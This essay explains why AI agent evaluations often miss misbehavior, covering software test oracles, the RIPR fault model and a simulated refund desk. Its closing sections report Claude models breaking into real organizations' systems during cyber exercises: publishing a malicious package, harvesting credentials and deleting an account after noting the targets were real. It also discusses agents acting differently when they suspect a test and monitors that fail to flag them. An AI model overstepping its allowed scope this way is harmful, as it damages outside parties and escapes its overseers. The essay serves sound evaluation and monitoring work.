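# Why exercising an AI agent's behavior is not the same as detecting its misbehavior

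## Tests, oracles and agent evaluations

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's observed behavior is acceptable. It may be a rule, a reference answer, a comparison with another program, a model or a person. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Even when it is easy to make a program do something, it is often hard to tell whether it did the right thing. Researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1970s, mostly with conventional programs in mind. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools. The oracle problem now matters for agents too, because developers judge them largely by running them on test tasks and grading what they do.

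### Where the term comes from

*A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes an ordinary test in four steps. The tester picks an input, works out what a correct program would return for it, runs the program, and compares the two results. The oracle is the mechanism that predicts the correct result and compares it with the actual one. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is a line of arithmetic that checks, for example, that an input of 3 returns 9.

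The term "oracle" goes back to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a survey chapter three years later, Howden described an oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which could be a table, a hand calculation or even an informal description of the program's purpose.

For some programs, no such mechanism is within reach. Elaine Weyuker called these programs non-testable in a 1982 paper. A simple example is a program written to find an answer nobody has, since there would be no reason to write it if the correct answer were already available. A tester can still run a non-testable program on any number of inputs, but has no feasible way to tell the right outputs from the wrong ones.

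Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often reject a result without knowing the right one. Michael Bolton, who writes about software testing at DevelopSense, gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, which must be wrong because no cosine is greater than 1. Bolton argues from such cases, against Howden's definition, that an oracle cannot establish that a program is correct. It can only help people recognize a problem, and a programmed check detects only the problems somebody anticipated and wrote into it. In another of his examples, a product returns the correct result and the automated oracle confirms it, but the product has also sent the user's name and password to identity thieves. The check passes because it covers only the result.

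### Four kinds of oracle

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle gets its information.

A specified oracle is based on a written statement of what the program must do, ideally in a formal language. For example, a stack is a data structure in which items are added and removed at the top. Its specification can require that adding an item and then removing it leaves the stack as it was, provided there was room for the item. If a test ends with a different stack, either the program or the specification has a fault.

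A derived oracle uses information from another source, such as the program's documentation or its past behavior. The most common example is the previous version of the program. After a change that should not affect existing functions, the new version should return the same results as the old one. Metamorphic relations, which connect the outputs for related inputs, are also derived oracles.

Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the particular program. A crash is nearly always an error, whatever the software is for, so testers can find faults by feeding random inputs to a program they know little about. Barr and colleagues add that this rule has exceptions, since a crash may be the desired behavior in a system built to find crashes.

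That leaves the human oracle, a tester who looks at what happened and decides whether it was correct. Human testers are hard to replace because they apply expectations and norms that nobody has written down, but they are also slow and expensive. Of the 694 publications, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones, 76 with implicit ones, and only 56 with how to handle the lack of an automated oracle. Yet Barr and colleagues describe that lack as usual in industry, where most testers had neither formal specifications nor assertions.

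### Partial oracles, misses and false alarms

The survey also defines an oracle formally. Let *a* be a sequence of test activities, meaning the things a tester does to a system and the responses the tester observes. An oracle *D* is a partial function that marks such sequences as true (acceptable) or false (unacceptable), so it may give no verdict on some of them. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that gives the right verdict on every sequence. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*), and complete if it accepts everything acceptable (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*). An oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete.

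An oracle is unsound if it accepts wrong behavior (a miss) and incomplete if it rejects correct behavior (a false alarm).

Testers also call an oracle partial when it checks only some of what correctness requires. For the squaring program, "the output is never negative" is a partial oracle. Given the input 3, it rejects an output of −9 but accepts 8, which is also wrong. Every correct squaring program satisfies the rule, but so do some incorrect ones. Errors can also be missed when an oracle has no verdict on a case. If a test report allows only "pass" and "fail", and nobody raised an objection, the case is recorded as a pass.

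False alarms can lower a score substantially. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company that develops the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found, among other defects, that the grading program rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. The low score prompted that investigation, whereas a miss looks exactly like a success in the results and so gives no reason to investigate.

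### What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act, for instance by searching a database, editing a file or making a payment. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent as a reactive system. The agent takes in information from its surroundings, the model reasons about it, the agent calls a tool, and the tool's result becomes new information for the next step. This loop can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. It is also non-deterministic, so the same request may lead to different steps and a different reply the next time.

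To evaluate an agent, developers first write a task, which states what the agent has to do and what counts as success. They also need an environment, which consists of the tools, files and databases the agent will act on, often simulated copies of the real ones. The agent is the model plus the software around it, and Anthropic points out that a test always measures the two together. A run is one execution of the agent on one task. Evaluators make several runs per task because the agent's behavior varies from run to run. An agent with a 75% chance of succeeding in each run has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three runs.

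Each run produces a run record, which contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The run also leaves the environment in a final state, which may not match the record. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

The last part of the evaluation is the grader, which is its oracle. A grader may be a program, a second language model or a person, and many evaluations combine them. Anthropic sketches a seemingly thorough set of graders for a support agent that handles a refund. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the company's policy. One program confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid out no more than 100 and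 sent a confirmation. There is also a limit of ten turns.

An oracle's criterion is the condition it applies, and this set has about ten. An agent could meet all of them without finding out whether the order qualified for a refund. Anthropic offers the list only as an illustration, and a developer could add a criterion for eligibility. But the developer has to think of it, because a grader cannot flag conduct that none of its criteria covers.

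### Why agents make the oracle problem harder

The squaring program has one right output for each input, but an agent usually has many acceptable runs, which may differ in both steps and wording. Huo and colleagues say that an agent's correctness is often defined over a distribution of outputs rather than a single point. What is acceptable can also vary with the user, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question. A strict criterion therefore raises false alarms on good runs that its author did not foresee, while a loose one lets bad runs through.

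Anthropic gives an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem. The run failed by the benchmark's criterion, though in Anthropic's view it served the user better than the expected solution. An airline might disagree. Partly because of cases like this, Anthropic advises developers that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Following this advice reduces false alarms by removing criteria about the path.

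A grader can also miss misbehavior when the relevant facts are outside the run record. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide? (2026)* contains a test case in which a customer has complained four times about receiving the wrong item, which looks like abuse of the refund policy. Internal notes, which the agent sees only if it looks for them, trace all four errors to one warehouse worker and instruct staff to approve the refund with a $50 credit and an apology. If an agent refuses the refund without opening the notes, its run record shows a suspicious pattern and a cautious decision, and a grader with only that record would have little reason to object. The evaluation can mark the refusal as wrong only because its designers wrote the notes. For a run in a real company, someone would have to investigate the complaints to learn that the refusal was wrong.

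Implicit oracles are also less useful for agents. A conventional program often throws an exception where it goes wrong, but an agent can fail silently, as Huo and colleagues note, and an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. For example, if an agent sends a well-formed request for a payment it shouldn't make, the payment tool will typically return a normal confirmation.

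### A refund without the check

The simulated customer-support desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) combines these difficulties in one small case. The desk has seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, and confirm that the order is eligible before issuing a refund. It must then refund exactly the authorized amount or, if the order is ineligible, escalate the case. Its reply may assert only what the tools' results support.

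Now a customer asks for a full refund on an order that does qualify. The agent skips the eligibility check but otherwise follows the procedure and issues the refund. The payment goes through because the refund tool does not enforce the check. Mohammadi designed it that way because a real payment interface would not enforce the check either. The customer receives the right amount, the balance is correct, and the reply is identical, character for character, to the reply in a run that followed the procedure. The replies match exactly because Mohammadi made the faulty run by editing one step of a correct one. A live agent's wording would vary. Mohammadi calls a fault silent when the run breaks the procedure but still ends in the refund or escalation that the case required.

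Skipping the check did no harm in this run, but the agent did not know that it would be harmless. The same desk also receives requests for non-refundable items and for orders that are past the return window, already refunded or another customer's. An agent that habitually skips the check is liable to pay out on some of these, and a set of tasks in which every customer is eligible would never reveal the wrong payments. Other breaches never leave a wrong balance. *CXBench (2026)*, a benchmark for agents in regulated customer service, has a banking task in which the agent files a dispute about a transaction. The program that checks the outcome compares the filed dispute with the customer's facts. It does not check whether the agent first gave the required disclosures, so runs with and without them can receive the same outcome verdict. A separate grader of the process checks for the disclosures.

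An implicit oracle misses the skipped eligibility check in the refund case because no tool crashed or returned an error. A comparison with an earlier version of the agent shows the same refund amount and the same reply. It would reveal the missing step only if it included the tool calls, and then it would also flag every harmless change in how the new version works. A specified oracle catches the fault if someone has written the rule that an eligibility check must come before a refund. A human reviewer who sees only what the customer saw cannot catch it. A reviewer with the full record and the procedure could, but would have to notice that the check is missing from the record.

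In this case the evaluation reached the misbehavior, because it put the agent in a situation where it could skip the check, and the agent skipped it. To recognize the misbehavior, or flag it once it has occurred, a grader needs a suitable criterion and a view of the run that shows the step was skipped. If the grader lacks either, the run counts as a success, and adding more refund tasks of the same kind only adds more successes. When any evaluation reports no misbehavior, readers therefore need to know whether its graders would have flagged misbehavior if it had occurred, and how anyone could find that out.

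## Four conditions for catching a fault

Software testers use a model called RIPR to distinguish the reasons a faulty program can pass its tests. The letters stand for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability, four conditions that must all hold for a test to expose a fault. Researchers developed the model for conventional programs, but with some adaptation it also explains how an agent can misbehave during an evaluation without anyone finding out.

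### The conditions in a five-line program

The model distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in the code. An error is a wrong internal state that results from executing the fault, such as a variable with the wrong value. A failure is wrong behavior that is visible from outside the program.

Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, illustrates the model with a small program that should count the zeros in a list. In outline, it works like this:

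```
count = 0
for i from 1 to the last position:
    if item i is 0:
        add 1 to count
return count
```

List positions start at 0, so the loop should too. Because it starts at 1, it skips the first item.

Reachability means that a test executes the faulty line, which any test of this program does. Infection means that executing the line causes an error, which always happens here because *i* is 1 when it should be 0. Propagation means that the error makes the output or the final state wrong, which depends on the list. Given 4, 6, 0, the program skips the 4, finds the zero and correctly returns 1. Given 0, 4, 6, it skips the only zero and returns 0. A tester who used only lists that start with a nonzero number could execute all five lines thousands of times and never see a failure.

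Revealability means that the test checks the part of the result that is wrong. Suppose the tester does try 0, 4, 6 but checks only that the count is not negative. The program returns the wrong number and the test passes.

### Voas's analysis

Larry Morell and Jeff Offutt worked out the conditions of reachability, infection and propagation in the 1980s. Jeffrey Voas then developed a way to measure them in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990), aiming to find the places in a program where a fault could most easily go undetected. A later version of the method, presented in *PIE* (Voas, 1992), is named after propagation, infection and execution.

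The method estimates three probabilities for each location in the code. To estimate execution, the analyst runs the program on many inputs and counts how often they reach the location. For infection, the analyst makes small changes to the code there and counts how often they alter the program's internal state. For propagation, the analyst alters the internal state directly and counts how often the output changes. If any of these probabilities is very low, a fault at that location will rarely cause a failure.

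Voas gives examples of code where faults are hard to catch. A program might divide *x* by 10,000,000 and keep the remainder. If *x* is nearly always a positive number below 100, the remainder is nearly always *x*, and many other large divisors would give the same result, so typing one of them by mistake would rarely cause an error. Or a program might output *x* times *y*, where *y* is almost always zero, so an error in *x* rarely reaches the output.

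This analysis needs no specification or oracle, because it checks only whether the altered program's output differs from the original's, not whether the output is right. It therefore doesn't show whether a test would detect the change. *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests* (Baral and Offutt, 2019) explains that this became a practical problem as testers automated their work. Automated tests check the output with assertions, which are conditions on particular values, and these often don't cover the part that is wrong. Li and Offutt therefore added revealability to the model.

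### How often tests miss the failures they cause

Baral and Offutt also measured how many tests meet each condition. Teams of students wrote 137 tests for a program that lists the times when students can retake a quiz. The researchers put each of the program's five known faults in a separate version. They ran every test on every version, once with the students' own checks and once with a check of the entire printed output. If only the full check failed, the test had caused a failure that the students' own checks missed.

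Across the five faults, the tests reached a fault 397 times, but only 27 of these executions caused an error. The other 370 did not meet the infection condition, so better checks alone would not have helped. All 27 errors propagated to the output, and the students' checks revealed only 8 of the 27 resulting failures, missing 70%. Professional engineers who tested the same program caused 14 failures and caught one, though they wrote only 14 tests. With a simpler calendar program, another group of students caught 116 of 163 failures. Some of those who missed a failure had copied the program's wrong output, such as an August with 30 days, into the test as the expected result.

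*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024), a much larger experiment, followed more than 43,000 deliberately planted faults through 1.1 million test runs in ten Java projects. In nine projects, between 60% and 95% of the runs with a propagated error ended in a failed test. In the tenth, the library jline-reader, errors propagated in about 75% of all runs, but only 22% failed.

Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test of a subscription service. The test charges a customer for one month, then checks that the payment succeeded and that the wallet is empty. It passes even though the planted fault has switched off the membership the customer just paid for, because no assertion checks the membership. A companion study, *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024), found that in some projects up to 84% of the planted faults that the tests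 had missed could be caught by adding assertions to existing tests, without changing their inputs.

### Why tests cannot be rated without their oracle

Testers often rate a set of tests by its inputs alone, for instance by how much of the code they execute. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) argues that such a rating is incomplete, because the same tests can be excellent with one oracle and worthless with another. Its example is a program that should output each number one step after receiving it. The program stores the number in an internal variable and copies it to the output at the next step, but it mistakenly doubles the number when storing it.

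Suppose the program accepts only the 100 whole numbers from −49 to 50. One tester tries all of them, each in a separate one-step test. Another runs a single two-step test with randomly chosen numbers. The table gives the probability that each tester finds the fault.

| Tests | Oracle checks only the output | Oracle also checks the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-step test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

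After one step, the doubled number has not yet reached the output, so an oracle that checks only the output can't catch the fault, however many one-step tests there are. After two steps it has, and the output is wrong unless the first number was 0, which doubling doesn't change. With this oracle, the single two-step test is therefore far better than the hundred one-step tests, but it is slightly worse if the oracle also checks the stored number.

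Staats and colleagues conclude that any comparison of test sets must hold the oracle constant. They propose that testers define adequacy for a test set and an oracle together, relative to a given program and specification. Which oracle is better also depends on the tests. An oracle that checks one variable may catch more faults than an oracle that checks another when the tests execute one part of the code, and fewer when they execute a different part.

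They also revise Voas's propagation estimate, which was originally the probability that a wrong value affects the output. The revised estimate is the probability that the wrong value affects something the oracle checks. This probability is 1 if the oracle checks the wrong value itself, and 0 if it checks only a variable the program set earlier and never changes again.

The example was built to make the ranking flip, so it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. But one case is enough to show that rating only the inputs can mislead. If a fault rarely propagates to anything the oracle checks, testers can write longer tests that give the error time to spread, or have the oracle check more of the program's state. Staats and colleagues suggest that adding assertions may sometimes take less effort.

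### The four conditions for an agent

To catch an agent's misbehavior, a test must first create a situation in which the agent can misbehave. The agent must then act wrongly. The act must leave evidence in the material the grader reads, and one of the grader's criteria must cover that evidence.

These conditions don't carry over exactly to agents. A programmer can point to the faulty line in the counting program, but an agent's tendency to skip a safeguard isn't located in any line, so evaluators can't confirm that they have reached it by tracing the code. They have to define which situation counts as reaching it. Infection changes as well. An error that never affects a conventional program's output may be harmless, but an agent's wrong act may be what the evaluator wants to find, even if everything turns out well.

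A customer's refund request is enough to meet the condition of reach, because the agent then has an eligibility check it could skip. A customer who only wants a delivery date gives it no such check. The agent acts wrongly when it pays the refund without checking.

A grader can catch a fault only if the fault changes something the grader reads. The reply and the balance match those of a correct run, so the only evidence is in the list of tool calls, which shows a refund with no eligibility check before it. Mohammadi labels each planted fault by whether it changes what a particular grader reads. In conventional testing, weak mutation testing drops this requirement and accepts any change in the program's internal state.

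Finally, the grader needs a rule that covers the missing call. Mohammadi's rule-checking program has a rule for the eligibility check, and it flagged all 50 runs in which the agent skipped that check. It flagged none of another 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. The wrong call appeared in the tool calls, but none of the program's eight rules covered it.

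### An example with 10,000 runs

Some invented numbers show how the losses combine. An evaluation consists of 10,000 runs, and 4% of them, or 400, reach a situation in which the agent can misbehave. The agent does so in 25% of these, which makes 100 bad runs. Evidence reaches the grader in 60 of the 100, and a criterion covers the evidence in a third of those. The evaluation therefore reports 20 bad runs and misses 80. As a single product:

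10,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.60 × ⅓ = 20

The developers could add scenarios of the same kind until twice as many runs reach the situation. They could also keep the same scenarios and write criteria for all the evidence the grader already receives.

| | Original evaluation | Twice as many runs reach the situation | Criteria cover all evidence received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the situation | 400 | 800 | 400 |
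| Bad runs | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Bad runs with evidence for the grader | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Bad runs reported | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Share of bad runs missed | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Extra scenarios double the number of reports, which may be useful if the developers only need a few examples to study. But the grader's sensitivity, the share of bad runs it flags, stays at 0.60 × ⅓, or 20%. Different kinds of scenarios might change it, because they could lead to misbehavior that leaves clearer evidence.

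A reader who knows only that the evaluation reported 20 bad runs also can't tell how often the agent misbehaves. An agent that misbehaved in 5% of the 400 situations, a fifth as often as the agent in the example, would produce the same 20 reports if the grader caught every case.

If no criterion covers the misbehavior, the last factor in the product is zero. The grader will flag nothing, whether the evaluation has 10,000 runs or 10 million. A statistical bound calculated from those zero flags applies to how often the grader flags a run, not how often the agent misbehaves.

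### Other causes of a clean result

Recognition fails when the run record contains evidence of misbehavior but the grader does not flag it. An evaluation can also report no misbehavior for other reasons, even when its grader works properly, and each of those reasons needs a different fix.

An evaluation may miss a fault because its runs never reached the situation where the fault would occur. Suppose developers want to know whether a support agent refunds non-refundable items. They can count the runs in which a customer asked for such a refund and the agent got far enough to decide on it. They must take this count from the tasks and run records, not from the grader's verdicts. If the count is zero, the evaluation has not tested that behavior, and the developers need new scenarios.

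The agent may also have reached the situation but behaved well because it suspected a test. Even a perfect grader would pass these runs, since nothing wrong happened in them, but they don't show that the agent would behave the same way in real use. To find out, developers can repeat the situation with fewer signs that it is artificial, or look at comparable cases from real use, and apply the same criteria to both. If the agent misbehaves more often when it has less reason to suspect a test, and the cases are otherwise alike, suspicion is a likely explanation. The agent may also mention a test in its written reasoning. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

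The evaluation may also fail to record evidence of the agent's misbehavior. For example, the agent might send customer data through a tool whose calls nobody logged. No grader could find this in the run record, whatever its criteria. A developer can check for this gap by performing the same act in the test environment and looking for it in the record, or by comparing the record with an independent source such as the network's log. The record must also belong to the right run. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, includes this among the requirements for an oracle and notes that when someone else runs the agent, evaluators also have to ask whether the reported record is authentic.

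A recognition failure shows up when a second grader, or a person who knows the procedure, reads the same records and finds misbehavior that the original grader passed. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of an agent benchmark, describes the oracle as the one part that the benchmark does not test, because the oracle would have to detect its own defect.

These causes can occur together. A set of runs may rarely reach the situation and also have a grader that would miss the misbehavior. Developers who add the missing scenarios but don't change the grader may then take the next clean result as evidence that the agent behaves well.

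### Can reach and recognition be separated?

One objection is that this division makes no sense for agents. A tester can execute a line of code without knowing what it should do, but nobody can write a scenario about a non-refundable item without already thinking that a refund would be wrong. On this view, choosing the scenario is part of deciding what counts as harm, so an evaluation that reaches misbehavior must have some means of recognizing it. Staats and colleagues give the objection some support, since they describe both tests and oracles as derived from a specification of correct behavior.

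The scenario's author has an idea of harm, but the grader will pass the refund unless someone turns that idea into a criterion. A scenario can also lead the agent to do something wrong that the author did not have in mind. For example, the agent might correctly refuse to refund a non-refundable item and then reveal another customer's address.

Mohammadi's experiment shows that evaluators can also vary recognition while holding reach fixed. Several graders judged the same 400 runs, including 200 in which a planted fault left the final reply unchanged. A language model that received only the request and the reply could not distinguish these 200 from their correct versions. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs. The situations and the agent's acts were identical, so the difference came entirely from what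 the model read and was told to check. The runs were scripted and the faults fairly simple, so these scores may not carry over to live agents, but the distinction between recognition and reach does not depend on them.

The objection is right about kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. The 4% and 25% in the example depend on someone having defined both the situation and the misbehavior. Without those definitions, an evaluator cannot count the runs that reached the situation or measure what share of the bad ones the grader caught. A person who reads the records with an open mind may still notice something new. Once they describe it, evaluators can measure reach and recognition for it separately.

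## Real intrusions that cybersecurity evaluations did not flag

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity evaluations and discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April. The company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth from January and examines the models' behavior more closely. The records contained evidence of every break-in, but none of the evaluations had reported one.

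### The exercises

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network, by any method, to retrieve secret information, called the flag. Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model so that it can design suitable safeguards, and runs them without the filters that normally block this kind of work. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built the exercises and their simulated networks.

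The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the environment's setup. The models therefore had no barrier to break through to reach the internet, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

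### What the models did

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It also kept looking for the flag and came across an outside party's machine. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information.

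In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In the most aggressive run, which Anthropic examined in detail, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found the real company, and it later deleted a user's account there. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. It also found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind in earlier break-ins.

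The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. A document in the fictional company's files told new employees to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to register, and at one point it looked for money to pay for the phone number it needed to get that address. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

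The last model was an unreleased internal research model from Anthropic. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for it, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, and assumed some neighboring machines were other contestants' exercises. It broke into one company's system and stopped after recognizing the name of a real business.

The four incidents comprise seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

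### How Anthropic found the incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on July 23, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24, it had found three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or one run in 23,501.

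Anthropic then tried to contact the three organizations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Evaluators therefore can't count on victims to report real harm, since victims may not notice it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own records.

The AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant records quickly missed another set of runs with internet access. In August, staff found these runs, which included the January incident, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organization that was preparing to investigate. The search had failed at choosing which records to examine, so judging the chosen records more accurately would not have revealed the incident.

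Anthropic then ran a much broader scan of 481 million records from training and many kinds of evaluation. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million records, about 2%. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

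That result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to measure the scan's sensitivity well. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The second stage also covered only records in which the first stage had found signs of internet access.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Claude, had compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, according to OpenAI (2026), two days after Anthropic notified Irregular.

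### What the evaluations checked

Most of the conditions for catching misbehavior were met. The open connection and targets that were unreachable or hard to breach gave the models an unplanned opportunity to attack outsiders, and they did. The run records contained the evidence, so Anthropic was able to find three incidents within two days of starting to look. The evaluations seem to have lacked a check for whether the attacked machine belonged to the exercise.

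This criterion matters more in a capture-the-flag exercise than elsewhere because the agent's task is to attack. Guessing a weak password is a good move if the server belongs to the fictional company but a break-in if it belongs to a stranger, and the recorded commands may be identical in both cases.

Anthropic has described the aim of the exercises but not the program that scored them. The aim was to retrieve the flag, which suggests that the scorer probably checked whether the model had submitted the right one. If so, it was an end-state grader, which checks only the final result, and a break-in along the way would not have changed the score. The Mythos 5 run timed out, the Opus 4.6 run used up its token budget, and the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely ended after the real company's system stopped responding. A scorer that checked only for the flag would probably have recorded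 these runs as failures by a model that wasn't skilled enough. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher, points to a similar gap in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's scorer, as the investigators understood it, did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had overlooked evaluations in its work on monitoring internal agents, especially evaluations in third-party environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. It has not said how large the sample was or whether it included any of the seven runs. A random tenth of the records would have had a slightly less than 50% chance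 of including at least one of the six runs that Anthropic found in July. The sample may therefore have included none of the break-ins, or the automated reviews may have covered one without flagging it.

Reading every record would not have been enough either. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that ordinary security monitors also flag most of the legitimate attacks in such exercises. The real intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic ran the filters that protect its released models on the records of the first three incidents. Each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, including many from before the model had reached the public internet. These filters would have stopped the break-ins, but they would also have stopped the exercises. Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations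 because they flag so much.

A monitor needs a list of the machines in the exercise to tell the two kinds of attack apart. In the scenario with the shared company name, Irregular says the instructions gave the model both the target's name and its internal addresses. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the prompts set no limits, since naming a target doesn't rule out attacking others. A check based on the company's name might well have allowed the attack on the real company with a similar name, but a check based on addresses would have flagged it. The addresses would also have to be exact, because the research model attacked machines close to its target on the network, and a rule that allowed all nearby addresses would have allowed those attacks.

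Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of the exercise, and to have them alert a person and end any run that exceeds it. This new requirement is the main reason to think no such check existed before. The prompts must also state the scope as an instruction not to use the internet, whereas the old ones stated only that there was no internet access. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from these incidents in testing, but this is modest evidence because the company built them after it knew what had happened. Another of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

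### A containment failure as well

Anthropic at first explained the incidents differently, in July calling them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had been misinformed about the internet and had mistaken real systems for parts of the simulation, arguably reasonably. Irregular likewise attributed most of the problems to its controls on internet access. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that as late as November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests.

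In a properly sealed exercise, every machine the model can reach belongs to the exercise, so a grader doesn't need to check who owns it. The designers could reasonably have relied on this isolation, and Anthropic still believes that it would have prevented all four incidents. But the environment was not sealed in January, and neither company knew until July. A check on who owned the attacked machines would have alerted them to the problem, even though it would have been redundant while the isolation worked.

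By September, Anthropic had also changed its explanation of the models' behavior. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behavior partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Experiments that edited the evidence in the records also counted against the earlier explanation.

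The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism, also looked less encouraging on re-examination. When Anthropic reran the model repeatedly from that point in the record, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had never fitted the explanation well, because its reasoning described the target as real. It assumed without checking that it had permission.

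Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Those audits are designed to find misbehavior, but they had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so they did not elicit the behavior. The capture-the-flag evaluations elicited it by accident but did not detect it. Anthropic has since added simulated tasks of the kind its audits lacked, and its models misbehave in some of them.

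The containment failure and the recognition failure had different effects. Isolation determines whether an agent's attack can harm outsiders, while recognition determines whether the evaluators find out about it. Each can fail without the other:

| | No check on which machines the agent attacks | A working check |
|---|---|---|
| Internet closed | Attempts on outside systems fail, and nobody learns of them | Attempts fail, and the evaluators see them |
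| Internet open | The agent breaks into real systems unnoticed | The agent may start a break-in, but the evaluators can stop it |

The four incidents belong in the lower left cell. Closing the connection would have moved them to the upper left cell, where the victims are safe but the evaluators still don't know that the model will attack whatever it can reach.

The check would be useful even if the intrusions were innocent mistakes. It would flag any contact with a machine outside the exercise, whether or not the model treated that machine as part of the exercise, and a person could then decide whether the model, the prompt or the network was at fault.

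Evaluators can act much sooner if something raises an alarm, as another test from the same summer shows. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, began a cyber evaluation on July 25 with internet access deliberately enabled. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. Models went beyond the scope of the test in 19 cases, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things registered accounts with outside services. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and that the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is still a long time for an agent to be active outside its test, and an alarm for unusual transfers could miss a break-in that moves little data.

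## What coverage measures and what it leaves out

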